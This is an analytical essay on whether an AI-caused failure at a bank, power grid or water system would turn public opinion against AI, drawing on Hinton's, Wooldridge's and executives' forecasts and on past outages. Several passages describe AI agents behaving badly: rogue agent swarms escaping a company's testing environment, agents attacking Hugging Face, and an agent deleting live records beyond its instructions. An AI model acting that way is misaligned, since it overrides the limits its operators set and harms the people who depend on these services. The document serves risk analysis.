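# Would a large AI-caused failure at a bank or utility turn the public against AI development?

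## The claim, who makes it, and the links it depends on

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, policy analysts and technology executives think one large accident or attack involving AI could turn the public against the technology and hold it back for years, as they believe the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident did with nuclear power. Several are thinking of failures at banks, power grids and water systems, which millions of people would notice within hours.

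The strongest form of the claim is that, within about a year, an AI system will cause a sudden failure that cuts off banking, electricity or water for a great many people. On this view, the public will blame AI, turn against it and stay opposed, and AI companies will have to develop it differently, more slowly or not at all. Nobody has made the claim in exactly these words. It combines statements from people who disagree about what kind of failure to expect and how much would follow from it.

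### Who has made the claim

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early version of this claim in March 2025, while President Trump's advisers were drafting an AI Action Plan. Its paper, *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), argues that public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that a single large AI disaster, in critical infrastructure or elsewhere, could likewise undermine trust and stall innovation. The paper calls for preventing such a disaster and doesn't predict when one might happen.

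Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, cited a different precedent in February 2026. He told The Guardian that the burning of the airship Hindenburg in 1937 ended interest in airships everywhere and that a similar moment is "a real risk for AI", as Landymore reports in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. He argues that AI is very promising, that its makers have tested it less rigorously than one would like, and that the commercial pressure to release it is "unbearable". His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that makes a major company collapse, as the London merchant bank Barings did in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses. *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems and reports that Wooldridge predicts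 one of these failures will happen.

Wooldridge's warning is more credible because he is not hostile to the field. He told his Royal Society audience that month that his lecture was not a critique of AI, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). But his examples only partly fit the claim about banks and utilities. The collapse of Barings ruined its shareholders while payments across Britain kept working, and a similar company collapse would not affect most people's water supply or bank cards. Landymore also describes Wooldridge's main worry as the safety flaws of chatbots, including their effect on users' mental health.

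By March 2026 The Economist was reporting a similar fear among the leaders of AI companies. According to Futurism's account of that report, they worry most that AI could soon be implicated in a "Chernobyl-style event". Futurism's own list of possible triggers includes military targeting, bioweapons and ransomware, but not a failed bank or power grid.

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that shuts down access to financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could start when a swarm of rogue AI agents escapes from a company's internal testing environment, or when a malicious person finds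 an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Axios also wrote that the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI would turn an "already wary" public further against the technology and the people who lead it.

This is the closest anyone has come to the strong form, and the evidence behind it is thin. The insiders are anonymous. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but told Axios that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. Other outlets repeated the story, but that adds no evidence for it. One of those reports, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, points out that businesses commonly rehearse for contingencies. A company will rehearse for a fire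 it thinks improbable if the fire would be expensive. The exercises therefore show that executives consider the event possible and costly, but only the anonymous forecasts are evidence of how likely it is.

Not all security specialists share those forecasts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

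AI executives may also have a financial motive for making this claim. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) observes that portraying AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. Their staff may therefore notice a danger earlier than outsiders do. This helps them judge what AI agents can break into, but it helps much less in predicting how voters will react, where an AI executive has no obvious edge over a pollster or a historian.

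Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave the most specific public version in November 2026. He told The Guardian that "our Chernobyl" would come at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and gave as examples an AI attack on electricity generation and a financial sector that stands still for a week. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (*На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*), Landymore (2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*) and the Serbian daily Kurir (*Apokaliptično upozorenje slavnog nobelovca*) report the interview. Hinton expects a milder outcome than Wooldridge's dead technology. He thinks society would recover, and that the shock might be enough to make world leaders other than Trump pay attention. He hardly mentions the public. He also likened an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the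 AI platform Hugging Face, to Three Mile Island, the lesser accident that came before Chernobyl.

So the proponents agree more on the analogy than on the forecast. Wooldridge imagines an unreliable product making a terrible mistake. Hinton and the executives imagine an attack, for which people may blame a human or foreign culprit instead of the technology. The outcomes they predict range from the death of the technology, through a stall in innovation and a political revolt, to attention from heads of government, so a single event could prove Hinton right and Wooldridge wrong.

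### Whether the event would be a black swan

Nassim Taleb, the essayist and former options trader who popularized the phrase in *The Black Swan* (2007), set three conditions for a black swan event. It lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. It has an extreme effect, and people explain it afterwards in a way that makes it look predictable.

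A failure at a bank or utility that executives rehearse for is not unexpected, so it does not meet the first condition for a black swan. Hinton has given a date range for it. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on 27 August 2026 warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. The second condition is an extreme effect, which is the point in dispute, and anyone who calls the event a black swan in advance has assumed it. The third is that people explain the event afterwards, but explanations for this one are already in print.

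Taleb's term "grey swan" fits better, since it means a rare and extreme event that people can foresee in outline. He also held that a surprise is relative to what the surprised person knows. In his example, the butcher's visit is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. Similarly, a week without card payments could be a grey swan for OpenAI's planners but a black swan for a shopkeeper who has never read their warnings.

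The timing and form may surprise the planners too. In October 2026, attackers hacked the temperature controls of hundreds of French shops, spoiling tons of food and setting several freezers on fire, according to *Will AI Break the Internet?* in the newsletter Obsolete. The Axios story does not list shop freezers among the targets. Still, the difference between grey and black swans matters for what follows, because it makes sense to look for the odds of a grey swan, while Taleb argues that nobody can calculate the odds of a black one.

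The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses "black swan" more loosely. His law review article *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) applies the phrase to catastrophic risks from AI that markets and regulators neglect, including slow and diffuse ones such as the manipulation of the information people rely on. He wants governments to prepare for such harms. A black swan in Kolt's sense need not be sudden, and there might be no single day on which the public learns of it. The claim examined here is close to the reverse, because it depends on a visible shock.

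Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, predicted a backlash against AI with no disaster to set it off, in Politico's feature on possible black swans of 2026. As of December 2026 that prediction has held up well. In March only 26% of the 1,000 voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a "ban AI" movement in the run-up to 2028. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI scepticism crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time in an August Pew poll. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most Americans in a September Politico poll accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Axios noted that much of the backlash up to September had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, none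 of which is a sudden failure.

The NBC poll results and the wave of alarm in September 2026 did not depend on a failure at a bank or utility. Other incidents did occur that year, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a vice president at the software company Quest Software credited the attack, along with posts from Anthropic, with changing how his customers talk about security. But the NBC poll came four months before the attack, and the September alarm came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and spoke publicly about the danger of rogue AI.

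Marcus's success complicates the claim in two ways. If opinion of AI was already falling, people could blame a later failure for a decline that would have happened anyway. And a public that already dislikes AI has less room to turn against it, so a failure might do more to increase the weight people give the issue than to change which side they take.

### Four terms

Hinton hopes for what people who work on AI risk call a *warning shot*, an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes people take a larger danger seriously. The harm can be modest, as long as people infer the larger danger from it. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) drew such an inference from the summer's reports of AI's destructive power and concluded that readers should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

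Political scientists use a related term, *focusing event*, for a sudden, harmful event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who did much of the work on the idea, added that the event is rare and that policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't manage the news first. An event can be a focusing event without being a warning shot. For example, after a week-long payments failure, Congress might hold hearings on banks' backup systems and never discuss the dangers of more powerful AI.

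*Critical infrastructure* means services whose loss quickly harms a whole society, such as payments, electricity, water and telecommunications. Banks are included because they handle payments and deposits, so a week without card payments would count as a critical infrastructure failure, but the collapse of a bank like Barings would not.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. A system that finds a flaw in a server, writes the code to exploit it and logs in is acting as an agent in this sense, while a chatbot that drafts an email is not.

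### The five links

The strong claim is a chain of five statements, each of which can be false while the ones before it are true.

1. **A large failure happens.** A bank, payment network or utility stops serving a great many people for long enough to hurt. Theft alone falls short. A hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, stole data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers in 2026, and Axios offered the case as a sign of the damage one person can do, but it is a different kind of harm from the one executives told Axios to expect.

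2. **AI causes it.** The failure would not have happened, or not at that scale, without an AI system's action or output. Banks and utilities also fail because of storms, worn-out equipment and ordinary software faults, and a failure of that sort gives no support to the claim even if the victim happens to use AI.

3. **The public blames AI.** Attribution, the public assignment of a cause, can differ from the technical cause in both directions. A bank may describe an AI agent's error as a technical fault, and customers may then blame the bank. Or people may blame AI for something it did not do. After the US outages of November 2026 the companies and officials involved reported no evidence of a cyberattack, and Obsolete held the AI industry responsible for the wider weakness of digital defences all the same.

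4. **Opinion shifts and stays shifted.** A bad week in the polls does not satisfy this link. The shift has to outlast the news coverage, and it has to exceed whatever decline was already under way, which after 2026 is a demanding test.

5. **AI development changes.** Companies train or release models differently because of the shift, whether under new law or through lost customers and investors. Dislike alone does not do this. People can resent a technology for years and go on using it.

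The claim needs all five links. Without the first two, there is no AI-caused failure, and any change in AI policy must have another cause. If the third breaks, the public is angry at a bank or a foreign government instead. If the fourth breaks, politicians can wait for the anger to pass. If the fifth breaks, AI is unpopular but otherwise unaffected, and the Hindenburg comparison fails because its point is that the airships stopped flying.

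Because the claim depends on five links, it is also less probable than it sounds when told as a single story. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each link's probability, given that the earlier links have held. To take hypothetical figures, if each link had an 80% chance on that basis, the chain would have about a 33% chance; at 70% each, it would have about 17%. The links are also not independent, because a very large failure raises the odds of several later links at once. A week-long blackout, for example, is easier to remember and harder for Congress to ignore than an hour-long one.

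Someone who asks only what the public *would* do after an AI-caused failure can assume the first two links and start at the third. Hinton, who gives dates, and the insiders who spoke to Axios make claims that also depend on the first two. AI development could still change even if one of the links doesn't hold. The kind of backlash Marcus describes could change it without any failure, and so could a failure that people wrongly blame on AI.

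## Deciding what counts as an AI-caused failure at a bank or utility

The first two links in the chain, a large failure and an AI cause, must be defined before anyone can judge whether they have occurred. A two-hour card outage at a regional bank is a failure, and if a programmer wrote the faulty code with an AI tool, AI had a part in it. Someone who counts such cases could say that the predicted event has probably already happened without much notice, while someone who counts only a national blackout that an AI system ordered by itself may wait a long time.

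### How large the failure has to be

Regulators already use size thresholds to decide which incidents must be reported, and they set them low because they want to hear of trouble early. The US Department of Energy requires utilities to report any incident that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer. The European Union's rules on financial firms' computer systems list more than 100,000 affected clients and more than two hours without a critical service among the criteria for a major incident. Storms cause outages above the US threshold many times a year, and few people outside the affected area remember them.

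An advantage of a low threshold is that small failures are common enough to count, which makes it possible to estimate how often they happen. A very high threshold, such as Geoffrey Hinton's example of the financial sector standing still for a week, matches the predictions better but leaves almost no past cases to count. It also risks making the argument circular, because if a failure counts as large only when it turns the public against AI, then large failures do so by definition.

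A workable compromise is to count only failures in which at least 10 million people in one country lose electricity, running water, or the ability to pay and withdraw money for at least 12 hours. In the United States, that would be about 3% of the population. Both numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and 5 million people would work about as well. But a threshold of 1 million people and four hours would include many events that most of the country forgets within a week. A crashed banking app wouldn't count if the bank's cards still worked, because customers could still pay and withdraw money.

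A failure that kills at least 100 people should also count, even if it affects far fewer than 10 million. A water treatment error that killed 100 people in one town could horrify the country, and it might affect public opinion more than a day without card payments.

Money lost is a poor threshold, for the same reason that a collapse like Barings's would not count. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) describes how a glitch in an automated trading algorithm lost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012. Such a loss matters to the claim only if it stops a bank from serving its customers, and then the count of people affected and hours of disruption already covers it.

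### Five ways in which AI could be the cause

The second link rests on a counterfactual test, which compares the AI system with whatever the bank or utility would have used instead, rather than with no system at all. Before banks had machine learning, they screened card payments with fixed rules, and those rules blocked genuine customers too.

AI could play five different roles in a failure, from the narrowest to the widest:

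1. **An AI system in operation makes a bad decision.** A fraud model declines genuine card payments, or a forecasting model puts tomorrow's electricity demand far too low. AI is the cause if the older software or the employee it replaced would have decided better with the same information.

2. **AI-written code or configuration fails.** The AI tool may have finished its work months earlier. Defective AI-generated code is among the risks listed in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the international body that coordinates financial regulators. AI is the cause if a human programmer would probably not have made the same error, or if testers would have caught it. Investigators can seldom be sure of that, because it is much easier to find out who wrote a line of code than to show that nobody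 else would have written it.

3. **An AI agent acts outside its instructions.** An engineer asks an agent to remove old test records, say, and it deletes live ones. Such a case usually passes the test easily, because nobody would have done this without the agent. The engineer who gave the agent access to live records is also a cause, but an event can have two. The economist Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point about the July attack on Hugging Face: the autonomy came from the whole system, in which a model had tools, data and permissions, rather than from the model alone.

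4. **A person uses AI to attack.** AI is the cause if the attacker could not have done it, or not on that scale, without AI. A lone amateur would usually meet that condition. A government's hackers, some of whom could cut off electricity before such tools existed, might not.

5. **AI changes conditions indirectly.** AI tools find software flaws faster than before, operators hurry to patch them, and a patch breaks something. The Financial Stability Board (2026) warned after its June meeting that patching is important but "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". AI is the cause if the operator would otherwise have installed the patch later, or tested it properly.

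The narrow reading of "AI-caused" covers failures of an AI system or something it produced: bad decisions, faulty AI-written code and agents that exceed their instructions. The wider reading adds attacks and indirect effects, where a person makes the decisive choice and AI makes that choice easier or more urgent.

Suppose a faulty update stops a payment network that serves 20 million people for a day. Whether this counts as an AI-caused failure depends on what led to the outage, although customers would see card readers stop working in every case.

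| What happened before the outage | Narrow reading | Wider reading |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system approved the update as safe, and staff would have caught the fault | AI-caused | AI-caused |
| An AI tool wrote the faulty line, and a programmer probably would not have | AI-caused | AI-caused |
| An AI agent installed the update without permission | AI-caused | AI-caused |
| An attacker planted the fault and could not have done so without AI | Not AI-caused | AI-caused |
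| A programmer wrote it in a hurry to close a flaw that AI had found | Not AI-caused | AI-caused |
| A programmer wrote it for an ordinary upgrade | Not AI-caused | Not AI-caused |

Most public predictions describe failures that count as AI-caused only under the wider reading. These include the attack on electricity generation that Hinton predicts, unless the AI system acts on its own, and the malicious user scenario in the Axios story. The narrow reading covers the swarm of agents that escapes from a company's tests, as well as Michael Wooldridge's examples of a deadly software update and a ruinous business decision.

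The choice of definition also affects how real events are classified. JPMorgan Chase blamed its November 2026 outage on a software bug, according to *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). In *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026), experts say hurried patching of AI-found flaws was the likely source of recent disruptions. If the JPMorgan bug came from such patching, AI could be a cause under the wider definition but not the narrow one.

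Failures involving AI-written code need particular care to classify, because there will soon be so much of it. One large insurer in the Financial Stability Board's consultation report used AI tools to write six million lines of code in 2025. As such tools spread, nearly every system that fails will contain some AI-written code, so AI will have been involved in almost any software outage. The definition of "AI-caused" therefore needs to consider what a human programmer would have done, or it would cover almost every failure caused by software.

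In many cases, regulators' records can't yet show whether AI caused a failure. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on survey responses from 28 authorities about how they track AI. Many collect general data on outages and cyber incidents, but the board noted that AI-specific events can be hard to identify in that data. For now, judging a particular failure depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

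### Where banks use AI, and how an error reaches payments

According to the Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation report, banks use AI most confidently in operations and risk management and more cautiously for core financial decisions. Fraud checks are the use closest to everyday payments. One large international bank already used AI tools to monitor more than 80 million signals a day, and it has added an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The bank's analysts review every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year.

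Banks also use AI to score loan applicants and to spot borrowers who are running short of cash. Trading firms use machine learning to forecast volatility and choose portfolios, though the board found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely on its own. Programmers at many institutions use AI tools to write, debug and review code.

An error in credit scoring would take months to do visible damage, as loans went bad. A trading error can cost a fortune in minutes, but the firm's owners bear the loss first. Errors in fraud checks or software maintenance are more dangerous for the public because they can affect every payment.

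A fraud-check failure might begin with an agent proposing too broad a rule, such as one that flags a common kind of purchase. Analysts approve it because it performed well on past data. The bank's systems then apply it to every card payment within a fraction of a second and decline genuine customers' cards. Some customers try again several times, which may look even more like fraud. Staff notice the jump in declined payments and restore the previous rules. The failure would probably last minutes or hours and affect one bank, so it would fall well short of the threshold of 10 million people for 12 hours unless the bank was very large and its staff were very slow to respond.

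A faulty update to a bank's ledger, the record of who owns what, could do far more damage. If the update merely stops the ledger, staff can restore the previous version. But if it writes wrong balances for several hours before anyone notices, restoring that version would erase the genuine payments made in the meantime. Staff have to work out which balances are right before they let customers spend, and the bank's payments to other banks may be delayed until then. An AI agent with access to many connected systems could make the repair even harder. The board warned that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and that its actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

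### How an outage becomes a run, and what stops it

An outage turns into a run when customers start to doubt that their money is there. Customers who regain access then withdraw what they can, and other banks hold on to cash instead of lending it. A sound bank can fail this way, because it has lent out most of its deposits and can't call in the loans overnight.

Danielsson, who teaches at the London School of Economics, writes that firms contain most cyber incidents and that even costly ones don't threaten the whole financial system. The danger comes when an incident hits while markets are already under stress, which he calls a double coincidence. People then take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent, rather than that its computers have failed. He thinks AI would also speed up the panic, because a convincing fake report that a bank is failing can spread in seconds, and banks'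 treasury departments, which manage their cash, already use AI heavily. A run that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

Several defences stand in the way, and each covers a different stage:

- **Manual fallback** works first. Staff can switch off a faulty model and return to older rules, some card terminals can approve small payments offline, and shops can take cash. These measures restore some service without solving the underlying fault, and they work less well where few people carry cash.
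- **Trading halts** give people time to check the news. US stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%. A halt does nothing for a customer whose card doesn't work, and Danielsson warns that halts can interact with automated selling and make other markets more disorderly.
- **Deposit insurance** removes most households' reason to run. In the United States it normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Companies with millions in their accounts still have a reason to leave, and the insurance doesn't restore anyone's access during an outage.
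- **Central bank lending** lets a solvent bank meet withdrawals by borrowing against its assets. But the money has to reach the bank, and Danielsson points out that a failure of the payment system itself would block it.

These defences are a good reason to expect most AI errors at banks to stay small. They are weaker against a fault in the shared payment system than against a fault at one bank, and a failure would almost have to be in the shared system or at a very large bank to meet the size threshold.

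According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole, but the committee thought the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". It asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The trade body UK Finance (2026) reports that by July the committee had concluded that advances in AI since December 2025 had already raised the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses. The two judgements are compatible, because the March one was about firms' own use of AI, which mostly concerns the narrow reading, while the July one was about how more capable AI affects everyone's security, which mostly concerns the wider reading.

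### When many banks rely on the same few models

Danielsson's best-known worry is that financial institutions will rely on similar AI. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so Danielsson expects most banks, funds and regulators to use the same few models and suppliers of financial data. Their systems would then detect the same danger at the same moment and sell the same assets. With nobody willing to buy, prices would fall further than the news justified. Human traders disagree more, which steadies the market.

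He adds that if the shared model missed a weakness, all its users would miss it too, including the regulators who are supposed to notice what individual banks overlook. When every institution reported that things were fine, people would take the agreement as evidence that they were. The models would also be least reliable in a crisis, because they are trained on data in which crises are rare, but people would have come to trust them after seeing them perform well in ordinary times.

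The mechanism is plausible, and similar ones predate modern AI. Danielsson cites the crash of October 1987, to which automated selling contributed, and the losses of August 2007, when funds with the same strategies sold together. These precedents make the counterfactual test harder to pass, because an investigator would have to show that AI made the next crash larger or faster than ordinary software and human imitation would have made it. Danielsson also allows that AI systems would calm the market, by holding their positions or buying, if they assessed a shock as mild.

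Danielsson's argument is also mostly a forecast. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that financial institutions apparently made limited use of generative AI for critical functions, and that few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Bank of England officials told Parliament in April 2026 that they were running scenario analysis and simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Even if he is right, a market crash satisfies the first link only if it stops people from getting to their money.

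### Whether AI has raised or lowered banks' losses so far

The best statistical evidence on banks' own use of AI comes from McLemore and Mihov, one of whom works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They asked whether banks that invest more in AI have higher or lower operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events such as fraud. They used confidential reports on 259,408 losses between 2010 and 2018 at 36 large US banks, which held about 82% of the industry's assets. They measured AI investment by the share of each bank's employees whose résumés showed AI-related jobs, patents or publications.

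Banks with a larger share of AI staff had higher operational losses. A one-standard-deviation difference in that share was associated with losses 24% higher, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank.

Banks with large losses might hire AI specialists to reduce them, so McLemore and Mihov tested in two ways whether the losses explained the hiring. First, they looked at which banks had long recruited from universities with strong AI research, since those banks could hire AI staff more easily for reasons that had little to do with later losses. The relationship between AI staff and losses held. Second, they found that future increases in AI staff did not predict current losses. The extra losses appeared about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff and did not persist, which looks like the trouble that comes with any new system. They were smaller at banks with stronger risk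 management.

The study gives only modest support, however, on the question of a large failure. About 70% of the dollar losses in the sample came from clients, products and business practices, a category that includes fines and settlements. Losses in the category that covers system outages rose with AI investment, but this result was statistically weaker than those for outside fraud and client problems. Severe losses also became more common, by 22% to 30% for the same difference in AI staff. But even the most severe 1% of losses were far from a national emergency, averaging 0.012% of a bank's assets, which would be about $21 million at the median bank.

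The data also end in 2018, before banks had generative AI or agents. Newer systems could be worse because they act with less supervision, or better because they catch faults that people miss. McLemore and Mihov cite other research in which AI steadied firms' earnings and reduced bad loans, and they warn against extending their result to other kinds of risk. Their study suggests that new AI temporarily adds to banks' ordinary problems, but it is weak evidence about a rare disaster.

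### How a failure would spread through a power grid

A power grid failure can affect a much larger area than a failure at a single bank, and it can happen within seconds. Operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and most grids have little stored electricity to cover a large gap.

Grid operators run the power system in three stages. The first is forecasting, where they estimate demand and the output of wind and solar farms for the coming hours and days. They have used machine learning for this for years. The second is dispatch, where they decide which power plants should run and how hard, mostly with conventional optimisation software that people supervise. The third is protection, where equipment disconnects a line or generator within a fraction of a second when its current, voltage or frequency leaves a safe range. Protection relies mainly on fixed settings that engineers chose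 in advance, so AI has the smallest role at this stage.

A bad AI forecast of electricity demand would do limited damage by itself. If a model underestimated evening demand, operators would find too few plants running, call on reserves and buy power from neighbouring grids. They keep reserves because forecasts have always been wrong to some degree. The shortage becomes dangerous if a large plant or line fails at the same time, much as a payments outage becomes dangerous during a banking panic.

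Cascading grid failures usually start when a heavily loaded line disconnects. Its power shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload some of them. Protective equipment disconnects those too, and the load shifts again. Voltage falls in parts of the network, and generators disconnect to avoid damage. With less generation, frequency falls across the whole grid and more plants disconnect. Restarting a dead grid can take several hours to days, because most power stations need outside electricity to start.

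Grid operators try to stop this at the first step by running the network so that it can lose any one major line or plant without overloading the rest. If that fails, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to save supply for the others (load shedding). Operators can also split the grid into islands so that a failure in one does not spread to the others.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company that has forecast an AI-caused infrastructure shutdown by 2028, describes a failure in which these defences cause the damage. In its example, a predictive model with wrong settings classifies ordinary demand as instability. The grid's controls respond by isolating regions or shedding load, and whole regions lose power without any overload. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster suggests the original mistake could be as small as "a misplaced decimal". Sudden load shedding also leaves generators producing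 too much power, so a large false alarm might cause a real emergency.

This can happen only if the model can act on its own conclusion. A model that only advises an operator can be wrong without turning anything off, and Gartner gives no example of a national grid that has handed this authority to AI. The mechanism Gartner describes also may not meet the counterfactual test, since a misplaced decimal in ordinary control software could cut off power too. AI would be the cause if the model was so opaque that engineers missed an error they would have noticed in simpler software. Gartner does argue that even developers can't always predict how a small configuration change will alter a complex model. It recommends testing changes on a simulated copy of the system, rolling back changes that go wrong, and providing an override that only authorised operators can use. An override would help more with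 a wrong forecast, which takes hours to have an effect, than with a wrong disconnection, which takes effect before anyone can intervene.

In January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, documented a more indirect effect. In July 2024, faults on a transmission line had led data centres to switch to their own backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of a large power station, disappeared from the grid almost at once. Voltage rose, but operators brought it back down and no blackout followed. If a larger event of this kind did cause a blackout, it might count as AI-caused under the wider reading, but only if the data centres would not have been there, or not on that scale, without AI. It would not count under the narrow reading, because no AI system's decision or code would have failed.

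### Water

Water systems fail more slowly and over smaller areas. Utilities can use AI to predict demand, find leaks and advise on chemical doses, and an error in any of these could in principle stop pumps or leave water improperly treated. But tanks and reservoirs often hold enough treated water for hours or longer, and operators can work many pumps and valves by hand. The United States also has about 50,000 community water systems, so a mistake in one of them could hardly cut off 10 million people. A long blackout could cut off that many because most pumps need electricity.

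Poisoning is a more serious possibility at a single plant than a loss of supply. People may drink badly treated water before anyone detects the fault, and reserve tanks don't help if the water in them is already unsafe. The main protections are water-quality alarms, limits on how much of a chemical the equipment can add, and warnings to boil or avoid the water. If these failed, a water disaster would be more likely to pass the threshold by killing 100 people than by leaving 10 million taps dry.

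## Estimating how often such failures happen

A forecast of the first two links should start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined population and period. There is no base rate yet for AI-caused failures, because as of December 2026, no publicly known failure of a bank or utility has both met the threshold (10 million people for 12 hours, or 100 deaths) and had AI as its established cause. But large failures happened long before modern AI, and ordinary software or automation contributed to some of them. Forecasters can count those to get a baseline, then estimate how much AI adds to it.

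### Six well-known failures

Six cases come up repeatedly in arguments about fragile technology. Only two meet the threshold, and neither was purely a software failure.

| Failure | Scale and duration | What went wrong | Software at root? | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast blackout, August 2003 | About 50 million people in the US and Canada; up to 4 days in places | Power lines touched trees while alarm software had stalled | Partly | Yes |
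| Flash crash, May 2010 | US share indices fell 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded | Automated selling in a nervous market | Partly | No |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | One brokerage lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes | Old code left on one server | Yes | No |
| TSB, April 2018 | Up to 1.9 million UK bank customers locked out; problems for months | Failed move to a new computer platform | Yes | No |
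| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers; hours to days | Faulty update to security software | Yes | No |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Most of mainland Spain and Portugal; up to about 16 hours | Voltage rose out of control across the grid | No | Probably |

The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), describes several failures besides the software bug that people often blame. At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more power than its rating allowed. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working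 again, and they first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42. The failure began to cascade soon after 16:05 and blacked out much of the northeast within minutes.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) located the bug in a program of about four million lines of code, but noted that the inquiry mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds people and organisations responsible for what they decided or failed to do.

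That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the counterfactual test is whether the blackout would still have happened if the alarms had worked. The operators would then have had most of an hour to act, for example by cutting off some customers to protect the rest. They might have wasted that time, since they failed to recognise the danger even when neighbouring utilities phoned them with warnings that afternoon. The software was probably one cause among several, so the 2003 blackout can go into a generous count but not a strict one.

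The flash crash is a similarly mixed case, and it did not stop anyone's bank card from working. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the US securities regulator (the SEC) and the futures regulator, share indices were already down more than 4% when they suddenly fell again. An investment firm was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as alarmed traders traded more. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day and buyers were already scarce.

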